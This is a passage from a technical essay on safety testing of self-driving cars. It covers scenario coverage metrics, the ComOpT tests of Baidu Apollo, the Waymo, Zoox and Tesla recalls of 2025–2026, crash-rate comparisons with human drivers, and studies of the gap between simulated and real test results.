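$$C_{\text{tag}}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|K|} \sum_{l \in L} \sum_{k \in K} \min\bigl(n,\, N(l,k)\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the set of tags, $K$ the set of categories, and $N(l,k)$ the number of scenarios in category $k$ that have tag $l$. The tester decides how many examples, $n$, each tag needs in each category. The minimum in the formula prevents a surplus of sunny scenarios from making up for a lack of rainy ones. De Gelder and colleagues devised the measure for libraries of scenarios taken from recorded driving, which developers use as a basis for tests, but it works equally well on a list of tests.

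*Coverage of recorded driving data* measures how much of the recorded driving the scenario library describes. It can be calculated, for example, as the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, or the share of nearby road users that take part in at least one. These measures can show that the library is missing a type of scenario, but not that the recordings are missing part of the ODD.

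Alexander and colleagues proposed *situation coverage* for robots, which measures how many of the situations a system could meet are included in its tests. De Gelder and colleagues explain that Alexander's group wanted a percentage that can reach 100% in practice. This rules out the distance driven and the number of scenarios run, which have no upper limit, and the number of failures found, because nobody knows the total.

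*Parameter coverage* is the share of a chosen set of parameter values, or ranges of values, that the scenarios include. De Gelder and colleagues consider Glasmacher and colleagues' version promising. But the tester has to keep the number of parameters small, or reaching 100% coverage becomes as impractical as running the grid of 9,765,625 tests.

"Our tests achieve 95% coverage" means little unless the developer names the measure and publishes the list of conditions behind it. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies of scenario generation and 10 earlier surveys, and found no standard metrics and too few ODD-specific scenarios. They propose an "ODD Coverage Score" to make methods comparable, but even with an agreed formula, each developer would still decide what goes on the list.

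### Two measures disagree about the dusk turn

Suppose a tester can run the dusk turn only four times. The tester splits each range in half and gives each half a tag, which makes eight tags. The only scenario category is a right turn with a pedestrian crossing. The tester considers two plans.

| Plan | Runs | Sun | Van | Delay | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, with slightly different values | Above | Near | Long | Fast |
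| First | 2, with slightly different values | Below | Far | Short | Slow |
| Second | 1 | Below | Near | Long | Fast |
| Second | 1 | Below | Far | Long | Slow |
| Second | 1 | Above | Near | Long | Slow |
| Second | 1 | Above | Far | Long | Fast |

The first plan uses all eight tags, so its tag-based coverage with $n = 1$ is 100%. But it includes only 12 of the 24 pairs of values, so its pair coverage is 50%. The second plan never uses a short delay, so its tag-based coverage is 7/8, or 87.5%, but it includes 18 of the 24 pairs, or 75%. A tester would therefore choose the first plan based on tag-based coverage but the second based on pair coverage.

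The second plan can include Run B, in which the car stopped too close to the pedestrian. The first plan never puts the van near the corner while the sun is below the horizon. Its closest run, with the same van but the sun at +3°, passes with a robustness value of +0.2. But if the software's weakness were pedestrians who step off the kerb early, only the first plan would test for it.

### Full and partial coverage of the same recordings

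De Gelder and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement using real data from highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles at six places on German motorways. They treated nearly every vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as following a braking car or merging into an occupied lane. Their 18 tags described the type, position, speed and actions of the surrounding vehicles.

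With $n = 10$, tag-based coverage was 100%, because each of the 180 combinations of tag and category had at least ten examples (the rarest had 12). But only about 75% of the recorded moments belonged to any scenario. In the rest, either no other vehicle was around or none fitted the ten descriptions. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding one more category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the 75% to 100%.

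That fix requires no new recordings or tests. Broad categories raise the figure even more. With just "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", every moment would belong to a scenario, but the library would contain almost no information about what happened. Errors in the software that extracts scenarios also distort the figure, because false detections raise it and missed scenarios lower it.

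The 100% coverage figure for tags would be the same whether or not the recordings contained rain, darkness or pedestrians, because none of the 18 tags concerns them. De Gelder and colleagues also distinguish coverage from *completeness*, which concerns whether details are missing from the data. A library can score well on coverage even if the recordings left out some vehicles' paths.

### ComOpT on Baidu Apollo

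Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021, *ComOpT*) tested Apollo 6.0, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, with a planned sweep of operating conditions. The tool starts from a list of categories and a list of impossible combinations. In a simplified example, the weather is sunny, rainy or cloudy, the road is straight or a T-junction, and the car drives straight on, turns left or makes a U-turn. There are 21 ways to pair options from two different categories, and 20 remain after excluding a left turn on a straight road, which is impossible.

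The first test (sunny, straight road, driving straight) covers three of the 20 pairs. An optimisation program then selects the test that adds the most new pairs, a U-turn at a rainy T-junction, which adds three more. Nine well-chosen tests out of the 15 possible combinations are enough to cover all 20 pairs. Declaring a pair impossible removes it from the total, so a tester who wrongly excludes a real condition raises the coverage figure.

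Each combination is still too vague to run, so ComOpT finds a matching place on a map of part of San Francisco and picks values from the ranges for each label. "Cloudy", for example, allows cloudiness between 0.3 and 1.0 and a fog setting between 0 and 0.3. Li and colleagues generated 15 combinations and ran each with three sets of values, for a total of 45 runs.

The tool then searches for collisions within those combinations. It records the car's path and picks points where a crash could happen, such as where the car crosses into another lane. It then adds a vehicle timed to reach such a point slightly before the car. If the vehicle arrives much too early or late, the tool moves the vehicle's starting position and tries again. It adds a vehicle only if the total number of vehicles stays within the range for that combination's traffic density.

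| Runs | Total | Any problem | Collision or near-collision | Other problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the sweep alone | 45 | 39 | 5 | 39 |
| With added vehicles | 273 | 243 | 130 | 225 |

The sweep revealed problems that a search for collisions could miss. Apollo could fail to make a simple right turn because it had not changed lanes first. It also sped up and slowed down repeatedly for no outside reason and ran red lights when it had enough room to stop. Li and colleagues count running a red light among the "other problems", so the five collisions and near-collisions understate how many of the 45 runs were dangerous. Some problems came from differences between the simulator's map and Apollo's own, so they may reflect the test set-up more than how the car would drive.

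Other results reflect gaps in the sweep. The map contained only straight roads, T-junctions and four-way junctions, so the sweep could not include roundabouts. All collisions between vehicles were from behind or from the side. Li and colleagues explain that the mapped roads had no places where Apollo would overtake in the oncoming lane, so head-on collisions could happen only if a simulated driver deliberately broke the law.

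ComOpT also focuses on planning and control, so a rainy run can count towards weather coverage without testing whether the cameras can see in the rain.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

ComOpT's results suggest that coverage is a poor guide to how many failures a test set will find. The added vehicles left the 15 combinations unchanged, so they did not increase coverage as the tool measures it. But the search inside each combination raised the share of runs with a collision or near-collision from 11% to 48%.

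This isn't a fair test of coverage, though. Li and colleagues did not compare the sweep with 45 random runs, give a coverage percentage, or count how many different mistakes caused the 130 dangerous runs. A sweep is meant to find different kinds of failure, and the same mistake could have caused many of those runs. ComOpT won a 2021 testing competition against more than 110 teams, but that result doesn't separate the sweep's contribution from the search's.

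A direct experiment on whether coverage helps find failures would run sets of tests with different coverage on the same software and count the distinct failures in each. The sets would need to be the same size, because adding runs raises both coverage and the number of failures found, even if coverage itself makes no difference. They would also need the same amount of searching within each condition.

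Humeniuk and colleagues seem to have got most of the extra variety in their highway failures just by varying the starting conditions. This is indirect evidence for spreading tests widely, but it doesn't show that a covering array would work better than the same number of randomly chosen tests.

### Conditions between the grid points

A sweep leaves the values between its test points untested. Test 5 in the array for the dusk turn has the sun below the horizon, the van near the corner, a long delay and slow walking. If the tester places the sun and van as in Run B, with a delay of 2.5 seconds and a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, the pedestrian comes into view when the car has about 3.2 metres to go. The car stops with a robustness value of about +0.1. With a delay of 3.0 seconds, the car has only 0.7 metres left and can't stop in time, but both runs give the same coverage because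 the two delays are in the same half of the range.

A finer grid helps but requires more tests. For ten parameters, going from five values each to ten raises the number of tests needed to include every pair of values from 36 to at most 116, using the arrays of Colbourn and colleagues. Including every triple takes at least 1,000 tests with ten values, compared with 185 with five. Refining the grid only where the robustness value is low takes fewer tests. After the +0.1 in test 5, the tester would try delays of 2.7 and 3.0 seconds, but could skip further tests around a run that passed by three metres. The sweep then supplies starting points for a search that would otherwise stay in one part of the ODD.

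A single run is also weak evidence about a condition. The array of 36 tests includes each pair of values 1.4 times on average. If a pair causes a failure in 1 run out of 10, a single run with that pair misses the failure 90% of the time. By the $3/n$ bound, a tester needs about 30 clean runs with the pair to conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 10%. Raising $n$ in tag-based coverage makes this requirement explicit but multiplies the number of runs.

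### Behaviour over time

Sequences of behaviour are harder to list than fixed settings. The pedestrian, who chooses between walking, hurrying and stopping at twelve moments, can cross the street in 531,441 ways. A tester could treat these choices as twelve parameters with three values each. For that case, Colbourn and colleagues give an array of 45 tests that includes every combination of choices at any three moments.

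But the danger depends on where the pedestrian is when the car arrives, which depends on all the earlier choices. The array might include two hurried steps at the right moments, but in a sequence where the pedestrian has already stopped three times and is still behind the van. A fixed sequence also can't respond to the car. De Gelder and colleagues discuss a measure that counts the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in recorded traffic, but object that it can't give the percentage covered because nobody knows how many sequences exist.

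ComOpT uses the sweep for the fixed conditions and an added vehicle for the behaviour. A tester could also run adaptive stress testing once for each row of a covering array. An array with 36 rows would require 36 searches instead of one, so each would have to be short. The tester would find out whether the pedestrian can cause a collision in snow as well as at dusk, but might miss a collision that only a long search would find.

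### Conditions missing from the list

All these percentages measure coverage of a list of conditions that somebody wrote. If "scooter" isn't one of the listed values, a sweep misses the children on scooters, as importance sampling did, even at 100% coverage.

Supporters reply that developers can add tags to the list. After a road incident involving a scooter, for example, a developer can add a scooter tag, and the coverage figure falls until tests include scooters. In the dusk turn example, which has eight tags, adding a ninth lowers coverage from 100% to 8/9, or 89%. Developers can also add tags based on failures found by searches.

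Once scooters are on the list, a sweep reaches them quickly. If "child on a scooter" is one of five kinds of road user in the ten-parameter example, it must appear in at least five of the 36 tests, because it has to be paired with all five values of every other parameter. At the rate in the earlier example, plain random sampling would need an average of 250,000 ordinary turns to produce one scooter crash. The five tests don't guarantee a crash, but they test the software with a scooter under varied conditions.

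Developers who add tags after incidents learn that a tag was missing only once an incident has happened. De Gelder and colleagues cite a metric by Hauer and colleagues that estimates how many types of scenario the tests have not addressed, which could at least show a developer that the list is too short. They also distinguish the ODD, the conditions a system is designed for, from its *target operational domain*, the conditions it actually meets in use. Tests that cover the ODD perfectly can still miss parts of the target operational domain, and de Gelder and colleagues leave how to measure that gap to future research.

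## The case for giving road experience more weight than simulation

A simulator contains only what its designers put into it. Sceptics argue that developers should trust real driving more than simulated tests because real driving also exposes a system to what the designers left out. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. A search that controls only a pedestrian's speed and the height of the sun will never produce the disco ball. A traffic model built from recordings will probably give it a probability of zero, and coverage lists are unlikely to include it.

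Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, make a similar objection to the industry's safety standards in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They argue that the standards concentrate on specifically identified hazards and assume that a human supervises the car. A human driver can deal with many hazards that nobody listed, but when there is no driver, the software has to deal with them.

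### A heavy tail of surprises

An incomplete list may matter even if each missing event is extremely rare. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that surprises may have a *heavy tail*, with so many extremely rare kinds that a car keeps meeting new ones. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a severe crash to a lottery jackpot in reverse, an event that matters a great deal but is too rare to appear in the training data.

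The invented example below shows why the number of kinds of dangerous surprise matters. Two cars each meet ten dangerous surprises per million miles. Their developers drive 3 million miles, then fix every kind of surprise they met.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 1 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| Surprises met in 3 million miles | 30 | 30 |
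| Surprises per million miles after the fixes | 0.5 | 9.997 |

The first developer has removed 95% of the danger, and the second has removed almost none. Even after 100 million miles, the second developer's car would meet 9.9 dangerous surprises per million miles.

Koopman warns that a heavy tail of unusual situations could also make it impossible to reach safety by fixing failures one at a time as they occur on the road. He expects that using road data to identify whole classes of these situations would help, because one fix might then cover thousands of kinds.

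Road data can also show whether a car faces a few kinds of surprise that recur or many kinds that are each rare. After 3 million miles, the first developer has met most kinds of surprise several times, while nearly every kind the second has met has appeared only once. A simulator can't show this, because its designers decided what it contains.

### The recalls of 2025 and 2026

US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For driverless cars, the resulting recall is often a software update. The reports contain the companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

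NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software fault in cars run by Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator. The cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drive on too early. Their software included features for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations but no collisions, and updated all 3,067 affected cars in November.

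Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents in Austin, Texas, on 12 and 14 January 2026. Not every pass was the software's fault, since investigators found that a remote assistance error had allowed one of the Austin passes, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

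Waymo's next recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo narrowed the operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. It was still working on a final fix when it filed the report in May.

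NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the software may have prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

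Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled 105 vehicles after a single event on 20 June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), heavy smoke hid a fire scene that nobody had yet marked off with cones. An empty Zoox vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind.

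NHTSA is investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras and requires human supervision. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect conditions such as glare that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's own analysis found that an update to the system that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so evidence from the road can be incomplete too.

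On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems about a pattern of cars interfering with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, flashing lights and cones. The letter names no company and sets no binding standard (Mondaq, 2026). NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, lists national performance standards among the work the agency had already begun.

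### Whether anyone had simulated these conditions

In all these cases, driving on public roads revealed the problem, which supports the sceptics. But the heavy-tail argument explains these recalls less well than it explains the disco ball, because school buses, cones, floods and glare are familiar conditions, and the companies had prepared for some of them. Waymo's car detected the flood water, and Zoox describes its update as improving an existing ability to detect heavy smoke. NHTSA states in its letter that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

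The public record doesn't show whether the companies had simulated these situations. None of the four recall reports mentions simulation. But in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requires Waymo to describe every test and simulation related to passing school buses. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks Tesla for tests and simulations related to poor visibility, and for the distances at which its system detects objects in fog, smoke and glare.

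The remedy depends on what went wrong. If a company never simulated the situation, better coverage might have revealed the failure. If it simulated the situation inaccurately, more runs of the same kind would not have helped. A company may also have seen the failure in simulation and judged it too rare to delay the release.

Supporters of stress testing can point out that testers could simulate most of these situations. The Zoox incident combined heavy smoke with a lack of cones, and a sweep of all pairs of conditions would include that combination if both were on the list. The school-bus fault appeared with a new release, so a tester could use the differential version of adaptive stress testing to look for cases where only the new software drives past the bus. Such a search could find this failure even if nobody had thought of it, because it arises from familiar elements. It is unknown whether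 such a test would have caught the fault before release.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The best evidence for driverless cars also comes from the same roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. It left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

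| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The study found 68% fewer crashes overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, in data that end in December 2024. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* instead puts the reduction at roughly 65% "last year".

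Until June 2025, Waymo had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. Of 372 reports about driverless Waymo cars, they kept 64. These judgments are subjective, but Waymo would have needed 203 crashes to match the human rate. For its true rate to be that high, the researchers would have had to wrongly discard 139 of the 308 reports they left out. Across all the companies in their data, only 16% of the crashes they judged too minor had any recorded police involvement.

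The mix of cities makes little difference either. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco, where the human crash rate was lowest, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage only changes the reduction from 68% to 67%. More seriously, the human figures cover whole urban areas, while Waymo operated in parts of them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Slower streets might explain some of the advantage, but the researchers couldn't calculate crash rates by speed limit.

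Crashes that caused injuries were 81% less frequent than for human drivers, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to injure. There were too few crashes of some types to support a conclusion. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but this figure is based on three crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher.

The study and the recalls are consistent, because a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone commits a serious error but adds nothing to the crash rate. Supporters and critics disagree about how much weight such errors deserve. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association, who wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by isolated incidents. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*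 that reducing total harm is only the starting point.

### How many miles are enough

Fifty million miles is enough to compare ordinary crashes but not deaths. The standard calculation comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND. They start from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ bound, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher takes

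$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes far longer, because it requires about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the same rate.

Fleets have grown since then. When NHTSA opened its school-bus inquiry in October 2025, it said Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take 2.6 years, but driving 8.8 billion miles would take 85 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went into use, and that developers would need other methods, such as simulation.

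In the data from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers in the four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's partly because every vehicle in a fatal crash counts separately. At this rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have included 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33% chance of none. Waymo had none, but that chance is too high for the study to show that its cars are less likely than human drivers to be involved in a fatal crash.

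A driving system would need to drive about 136 million miles with no fatal crash, or 215 million with one, to demonstrate a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Waymo counts 170.7 million driverless miles through the end of 2025, which would be enough only if they included no fatal crash, whoever caused it.

These calculations also assume that failures are independent, but cars with the same software can all fail in the same situation. Seven Waymo cars, for example, entered closed lanes on the same day. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman on what happens if all the traffic lights in a city go out. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars cope, 20 are in trouble at the same time. Millions of uneventful miles on ordinary days are little evidence of how a fleet would handle such a day.

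### Software updates and new cities

Adding up a fleet's miles ignores changes to the software between releases. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the school-bus fault, so none of those miles could have revealed it. At two million miles a week, a release used for ten weeks accumulates only 20 million miles, about 7% of the 275 million that RAND's calculation requires.

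Miles driven before a software update are still relevant, since an update leaves much of the software unchanged. But a developer who counts them needs evidence that the update hasn't made the car worse, and that evidence comes partly from simulation. Before release, engineers can run the new version through simulated situations that the old one handled safely.

Past mileage is also weaker evidence about new places. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities Waymo enters later or to other companies. Austin accounts for only two crashes in their study and 6% of Waymo's miles up to the end of 2025. Yet the city's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing its buses, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025). Teoh and colleagues' study also contains no evidence about freeways, where the construction-zone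 failures happened in 2026.

### The public's exposure to road testing

Learning from failures on the road exposes people who never agreed to take part. The first known school-bus event caused by the August release was on 22 September 2025, and Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. Its fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused and, as far as he knows, did not put safety drivers in the cars either.

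Safety drivers reduce the risk to the public but take on some of it themselves. Engadget cites a September 2026 TechCrunch report that Waymo and Zoox vehicles caused dozens of injuries to test drivers in 2025, including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops.

Human drivers would also kill people over the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate a fatality rate to within 20%, so the 96 deaths over that distance are not necessarily additional. But if the cars turned out to be more dangerous than human drivers, testing them on the road would have caused extra deaths. Supporters of simulation argue that developers should find as many failures as possible in simulation, where nobody can get hurt, even if the rest can only be found on the road.

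## Whether failures found in simulation happen in reality

Measuring the reality gap requires running the same situation in a simulator and with a real vehicle, then comparing the outcomes. There isn't enough public information to make this comparison for the recalls of 2025 and 2026. The few experiments that allow the comparison suggest that many simulated failures also happen in reality, but that a system can pass a test in simulation and still fail it on the track.

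### Two kinds of error

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead testers. A *false alarm* is a failure in simulation that the real system would avoid, while *false confidence* comes from a run that passes in simulation when the real system would fail.

Either could happen in the dusk turn. If the simulator draws the shadow beside the van too dark, the software may miss a pedestrian it would have detected on a real street. If the simulator leaves out glare inside the lens, the software may detect the pedestrian a tenth of a second sooner than it would with a real camera, which is enough to turn the failure in Run B into a pass.

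A developer with little track time will tend to use it on the runs that failed in simulation. These tests can reveal simulated failures that wouldn't happen in reality, but not real failures that the simulation missed. Suppose the developer simulates 1,000 versions of the dusk turn, and a real car would behave as shown in this invented table.

| | Real car fails | Real car copes |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 15 | 5 |
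| Passes in simulation | 49 | 931 |

Suppose a car fails 20 of 1,000 simulated runs. The developer repeats those 20 on a track, where the car fails 15, and concludes that the simulator is right three times out of four. But the car would also fail on the track in 49 of the 980 runs it passed in simulation, so the simulator found only 15 of 64 real failures. The developer's track results would be the same if all 980 passes were correct. The developer can distinguish these two cases only by also repeating some of the passing runs on the track.

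The errors also distort failure rates. In this example, the car fails in 2% of simulated runs but would fail in 6.4% of real ones.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same tests in a simulator and with a real car. The car, a Lincoln sedan with lidar and cameras, ran Apollo 3.5, an older version of the Baidu software than the one ComOpT tested. The researchers used GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and built a virtual copy of it from lidar scans and photographs.

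The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The pedestrian walks in a straight line at 1 metre per second. Three parameters vary:

- the delay between the car starting to move and the pedestrian setting off (7 to 15 seconds)
- the distance the pedestrian walks before hesitating (4 to 7 metres)
- the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds).

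A run counts as unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper but only 0.95 metres from its sides, so a pedestrian beside the car can trigger the rule without coming close to being hit.

Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 randomly chosen combinations of settings. About 2% were unsafe. Most of these formed one cluster, and the others had long delays that the track equipment could not easily reproduce. The researchers used plots of the results to choose seven tests for the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but had settings close to those of failures, and two had passed, as had all the tests with similar settings.

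On the track, a motor pulled a platform carrying a pedestrian dummy across the road. The table compares the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian in each test.

| Test | Simulated result | Distance in simulation | Distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | Unsafe | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | Safe, close to failures | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
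| M2 | Safe, close to failures | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | Safe, close to failures | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | Safe, like its neighbours | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | Safe, like its neighbours | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the 8 runs that the simulator predicted would be unsafe, 5 were unsafe in reality, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs it predicted would be safe, 14 were.

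Eight runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The limits of an exact 95% interval for 5 out of 8 are the solutions of

$$\sum_{k=5}^{8} \binom{8}{k} p^k (1-p)^{8-k} = 0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{8}{k} p^k (1-p)^{8-k} = 0.025,$$

which are about 24% and 91%. The simulator's predictions of failure could therefore be right a quarter of the time or nine times out of ten. Even this interval is too narrow, because it assumes eight independent runs, and the researchers ran only two different tests four times each.

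The predictions were still better than guesses. Six of the 23 track runs were unsafe, and five of those six were among the eight predicted failures. If the predictions had been worthless and the runs independent, the chance of five or more matches would be under 1%.

Both tests that failed in simulation also failed at least once on the track. One safe track run doesn't prove that a failure found in simulation was a false alarm. F1 was unsafe in two of its four track runs, so a team that ran it only once would have had an even chance of dismissing a real failure.

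### The near miss that passed in simulation

In one run of M3, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, which Fremont and colleagues call a very near miss. The distance in simulation had been 5.85 metres, which did not indicate a risk because it was larger than the simulated distance in S1, one of the two tests the researchers considered robustly safe. M3 stood out only because tests with similar settings had failed. One run proves little, but it suggests that testers who want to recheck passing runs should consider how similar runs ended as well as the robustness value.

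Even a small share of wrong passes could matter, because about 1,268 of the simulated tests passed and only 26 failed. If 1 in 15 of the passes were unsafe on the track, they would include about 85 real failures, five times as many as the 16 expected among the simulated failures. This rate is probably too pessimistic, since ten of the 15 runs came from tests that the researchers chose for being close to failures. The other five runs, of S1 and S2, were all safe, but five safe runs only rule out a failure probability above 45% (with 95% confidence).

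A tester would need to repeat 300 randomly chosen simulated passes on the track, all safely, to show by the $3/n$ bound that fewer than 1% of the passes are wrong. About eight people needed half a day to set up this scenario and another half-day to complete around 25 runs. At that pace, it would take 12 half-days of driving to test one right turn with one version of the software.

### Why the simulated and real runs differed

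Some of the difference came from the track equipment. The platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To reduce the effect of such errors, Fremont and colleagues took the actual settings from four track runs and simulated each five times.

They compared the car's paths using the *Skorokhod metric*, which measures the largest deviation between two paths in space or time, with one metre counting as much as one second. The deviation averaged 5 to 11 between track and simulation, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 among the five identical simulations. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the effect of a slight uphill slope.

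The simulator was deterministic, so the variation between identical simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A developer who simulates a test only once could record a pass when a second run would fail. Repeating the simulation helps, but as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, it can't remove systematic errors in the model. In all four cases, the simulated runs were closer to each other than to the track run.

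The researchers also replayed the track data to find out why the car had failed. In the collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In one run of F2, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way and going first.

F1 failed once because of perception and once because of planning, so fixing the cause found in simulation may leave another cause in place.

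### Small cars on a real and a virtual track

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, made many more comparisons by using one-sixteenth-scale cars. They tested three neural networks that steer from camera images, on an 11-metre track without traffic and on a virtual copy of it. In normal conditions, every network completed 50 laps without leaving the road.

The researchers then altered the camera images as the car drove, using 19 effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. They ran one lap in simulation and one with the real car for each of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength.

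The real car left the track without recovering in 191 laps, compared with 152 in simulation. The researchers also gave each lap a severity score, based on whether the car recovered and how early in the lap it failed. The scores matched in 58% of the combinations, while the real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%.

The simulation was wrong more often when the simulated car succeeded than when it failed. The study lists 86 combinations in which the simulated car completed the lap without a failure, and the real car failed in 25 of them, or 29%. Judging from the totals, about a tenth of the simulated failures did not happen on the real car. If Stocco and colleagues had followed up only the simulated failures, they would have found about 90% agreement and missed all 25 failures that the simulation had not shown.

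Some of these differences had causes other than the simulator. The simulated and real cars used separate networks, each trained on images from its own surroundings, so the two systems were slightly different. Each combination was tested for only one lap, so chance also plays a part. And a toy-sized car following an empty track is weak evidence about how often simulation gives developers of full-sized cars wrong results.

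Deliberate attacks on the images, by contrast, caused more failures in simulation than in reality. Stocco and colleagues computed patterns that, when added to every camera image, push the steering in one direction. The simulated car failed in 32 of 36 attacked laps and the real car in 22, and no attack had a worse result in reality. One network failed in 8 of its 12 attacked laps in simulation but in none with the real car. They suggest that noise and variation in real images make the attacks less effective. The same simulator can thus underestimate failures from blur and overestimate failures from attacks, so a single accuracy figure for it would be of little use.

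Comparing only the software's output can also make a simulator seem more accurate than it is. In normal driving, the networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and reality, but the cars' positions on the road differed. Delays and friction in the real car may be part of the reason.

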